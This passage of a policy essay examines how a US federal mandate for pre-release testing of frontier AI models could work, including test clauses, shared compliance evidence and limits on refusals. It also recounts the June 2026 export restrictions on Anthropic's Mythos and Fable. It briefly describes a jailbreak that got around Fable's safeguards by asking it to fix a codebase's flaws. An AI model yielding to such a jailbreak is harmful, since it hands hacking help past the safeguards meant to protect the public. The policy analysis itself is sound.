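For government purchases, provisional approval is a better compromise. A developer could sell its model to agencies for 90 days only if it had given CAISI the model before release, so CAISI's delays wouldn't hold up sales. If CAISI needed longer, it would have to extend the approval publicly and explain why, which would let Congress see the backlog. Agencies would still have to run their own tests before any high-impact use.

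Waivers would then be for emergencies, such as when an agency needs an unevaluated model to fix a flaw that hackers are already exploiting. Publishing the number of waivers would show whether they remained rare.

Reusable approval would save the most work, since 28 agencies could rely on one evaluation. But OpenAI wants evaluators to test systems as agencies deploy them, with safeguards in place, rather than the underlying model alone. A result for one agency's chatbot may not hold at another agency with different filters. Agencies can more safely share results about the underlying model.

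### Naming a test or pointing to a standard

A mandate could also lock everyone into a bad test. Khan points out that two of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control over a model and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measure yet. Definitions can take years too. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, according to Khan, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

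Consider two versions of a testing clause:

- The developer shall run Cybench and report the model's score.
- The developer shall submit the model to the cyber evaluation that CAISI lists as current on the day of submission.

A vendor can work out the cost of the first version in advance, and a contracting officer can easily see whether the vendor complied. But Cybench has already become too easy for the leading models. The second version stays useful for longer, but the vendor agrees to tests that may not exist yet, and CAISI could change a binding requirement by editing a web page.

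The second version is better if the contract still specifies which risks are covered, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. CAISI would publish proposed changes for comment, as agencies generally must when they revise binding rules, and new tests would apply only to models that developers submitted afterwards.

Another risk is that developers would write the tests for themselves, because CAISI needs their expertise and data. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to CAISI. For a risk that nobody can yet measure well, the contract could require developers to report their results without setting a passing score.

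### Could compliance with other laws count?

Developers that already have to comply with California and EU rules can fairly complain about a third set of paperwork. OpenAI wants common standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions. That would take work because, as Khan observes, the existing laws and commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

A federal contract doesn't have to wait for common standards. It could accept evidence that a developer prepared for someone else, as long as the evidence answered the contract's own questions:

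| Contract duty | What could count | What the developer would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | The framework it publishes under SB 53 | Coverage of any risk that the framework omits |
| Pre-release testing | Full results of an EU evaluation of the same model version | Results with safeguards reduced, and access for CAISI to repeat the tests |
| Incident reporting | The report it sends to a state or the EU | A copy to CAISI within the contract's deadline |
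| Outside verification | An independent audit done for another purpose | Checks on any duty that the audit skipped |

The contract should allow evidence prepared for another authority, but that authority's verdict should not be enough to show compliance. If any state's certificate were enough, a developer could choose the most lenient state. The contract should also set out each duty in full, because a clause that merely required compliance with SB 53 could end up requiring nothing if Congress overrode state laws on frontier safety, as OpenAI wants.

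State law can also recognize federal rules. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then meet the state's reporting requirements by following them. But compliance with a contract shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic (2026) similarly argues that compliance with federal regulation shouldn't by itself confer immunity under state law.

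### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The most serious objection to a mandate is that officials could use the power it gives them over contracts to punish a company they dislike. In June 2026 the government acted quickly against a developer even without one.

Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected users because of the model's hacking abilities. It then released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

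The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

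The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* objected to how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release. Bove notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

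In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and access to Fable returned worldwide. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

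None of this proves that the government acted in bad faith. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, and the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But the government was already in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain-risk designation, and it published too little for outsiders to tell whether it acted for security reasons or in reprisal.

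### Is there already a licensing system?

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence. But in October, Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that a licensing system now exists in practice. In a fuller version of the argument for the Center for American Progress, he says the action against Anthropic and the government's handling of GPT-5.6 together created this system.

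In June, an article in Just Security had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a licence without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. Both arguments can be right, because a court can strike down an order, but OpenAI agreed to a request. That makes an informal system harder to challenge than a written mandate would be.

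The administration has also resisted efforts to find out how its system works. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the testing framework and its legal basis in August and sued on September 1 (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

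The government then reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit but declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in its official reply of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The framework itself is seven pages long. The government may have good reason to hide test questions from hackers and developers, but secrecy is much harder to justify for deadlines, legal authority or the rules for choosing who gets early access.

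Some critics conclude that testing should stay voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI can already test models by agreement, and that any regulatory "choke point" will become a political tool for later administrations. Kristian Stout welcomes voluntary review in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warns that it could still turn into gatekeeping that favours incumbents.

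These critics are right that a mandate would give officials another way to apply pressure, and refusing to buy a product is easier than banning it. But keeping the framework voluntary didn't protect Anthropic in June. Guidance also gives a developer no deadline, no right to an explanation and nothing to appeal.

### Limits on the power to refuse

A mandate could give developers those protections through four rules:

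- Published criteria: the law lists the only grounds for refusing a developer or model, such as dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, or a failure to report incidents. A company's politics and its criticism of the government can't count.
- Written reasons: within five working days of a refusal, CAISI tells the developer which requirement it failed and supplies enough evidence to reproduce the finding, under secure conditions if necessary.
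- Recusal: officials take no part in decisions about a company in which they have a financial interest or for which they recently worked.
- Review: the developer can appeal to a judge outside the agency, and a decision comes within weeks.

The published criteria should also keep "unbiased AI" terms out of the safety decision, or a test for hacking skills could become a way to enforce a viewpoint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A similar precaution would make sense for contracts. Early access to models needs criteria too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election but not the other's. Liu, in a proposal for the Federation of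 American Scientists, wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access, based on what the organisations do.

Recusal is difficult because an experienced evaluator will often have worked for the company under review or for one of its rivals. There are only about five frontier developers, and Khan notes that CAISI has to hire from them because few other people have the expertise. CAISI could have staff with a different background, or one of the federally funded research centres, repeat each evaluation.

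Review has to be fast to be useful. A company that loses a federal contract can already protest to the Government Accountability Office, which normally decides within 100 days. But a developer may have replaced its model by then. Judges may also defer to officials who cite national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the supply-chain-risk designation.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses, and perhaps to give itself the power to override the decision. Safeguards that applied only to purchasing wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department used export controls.
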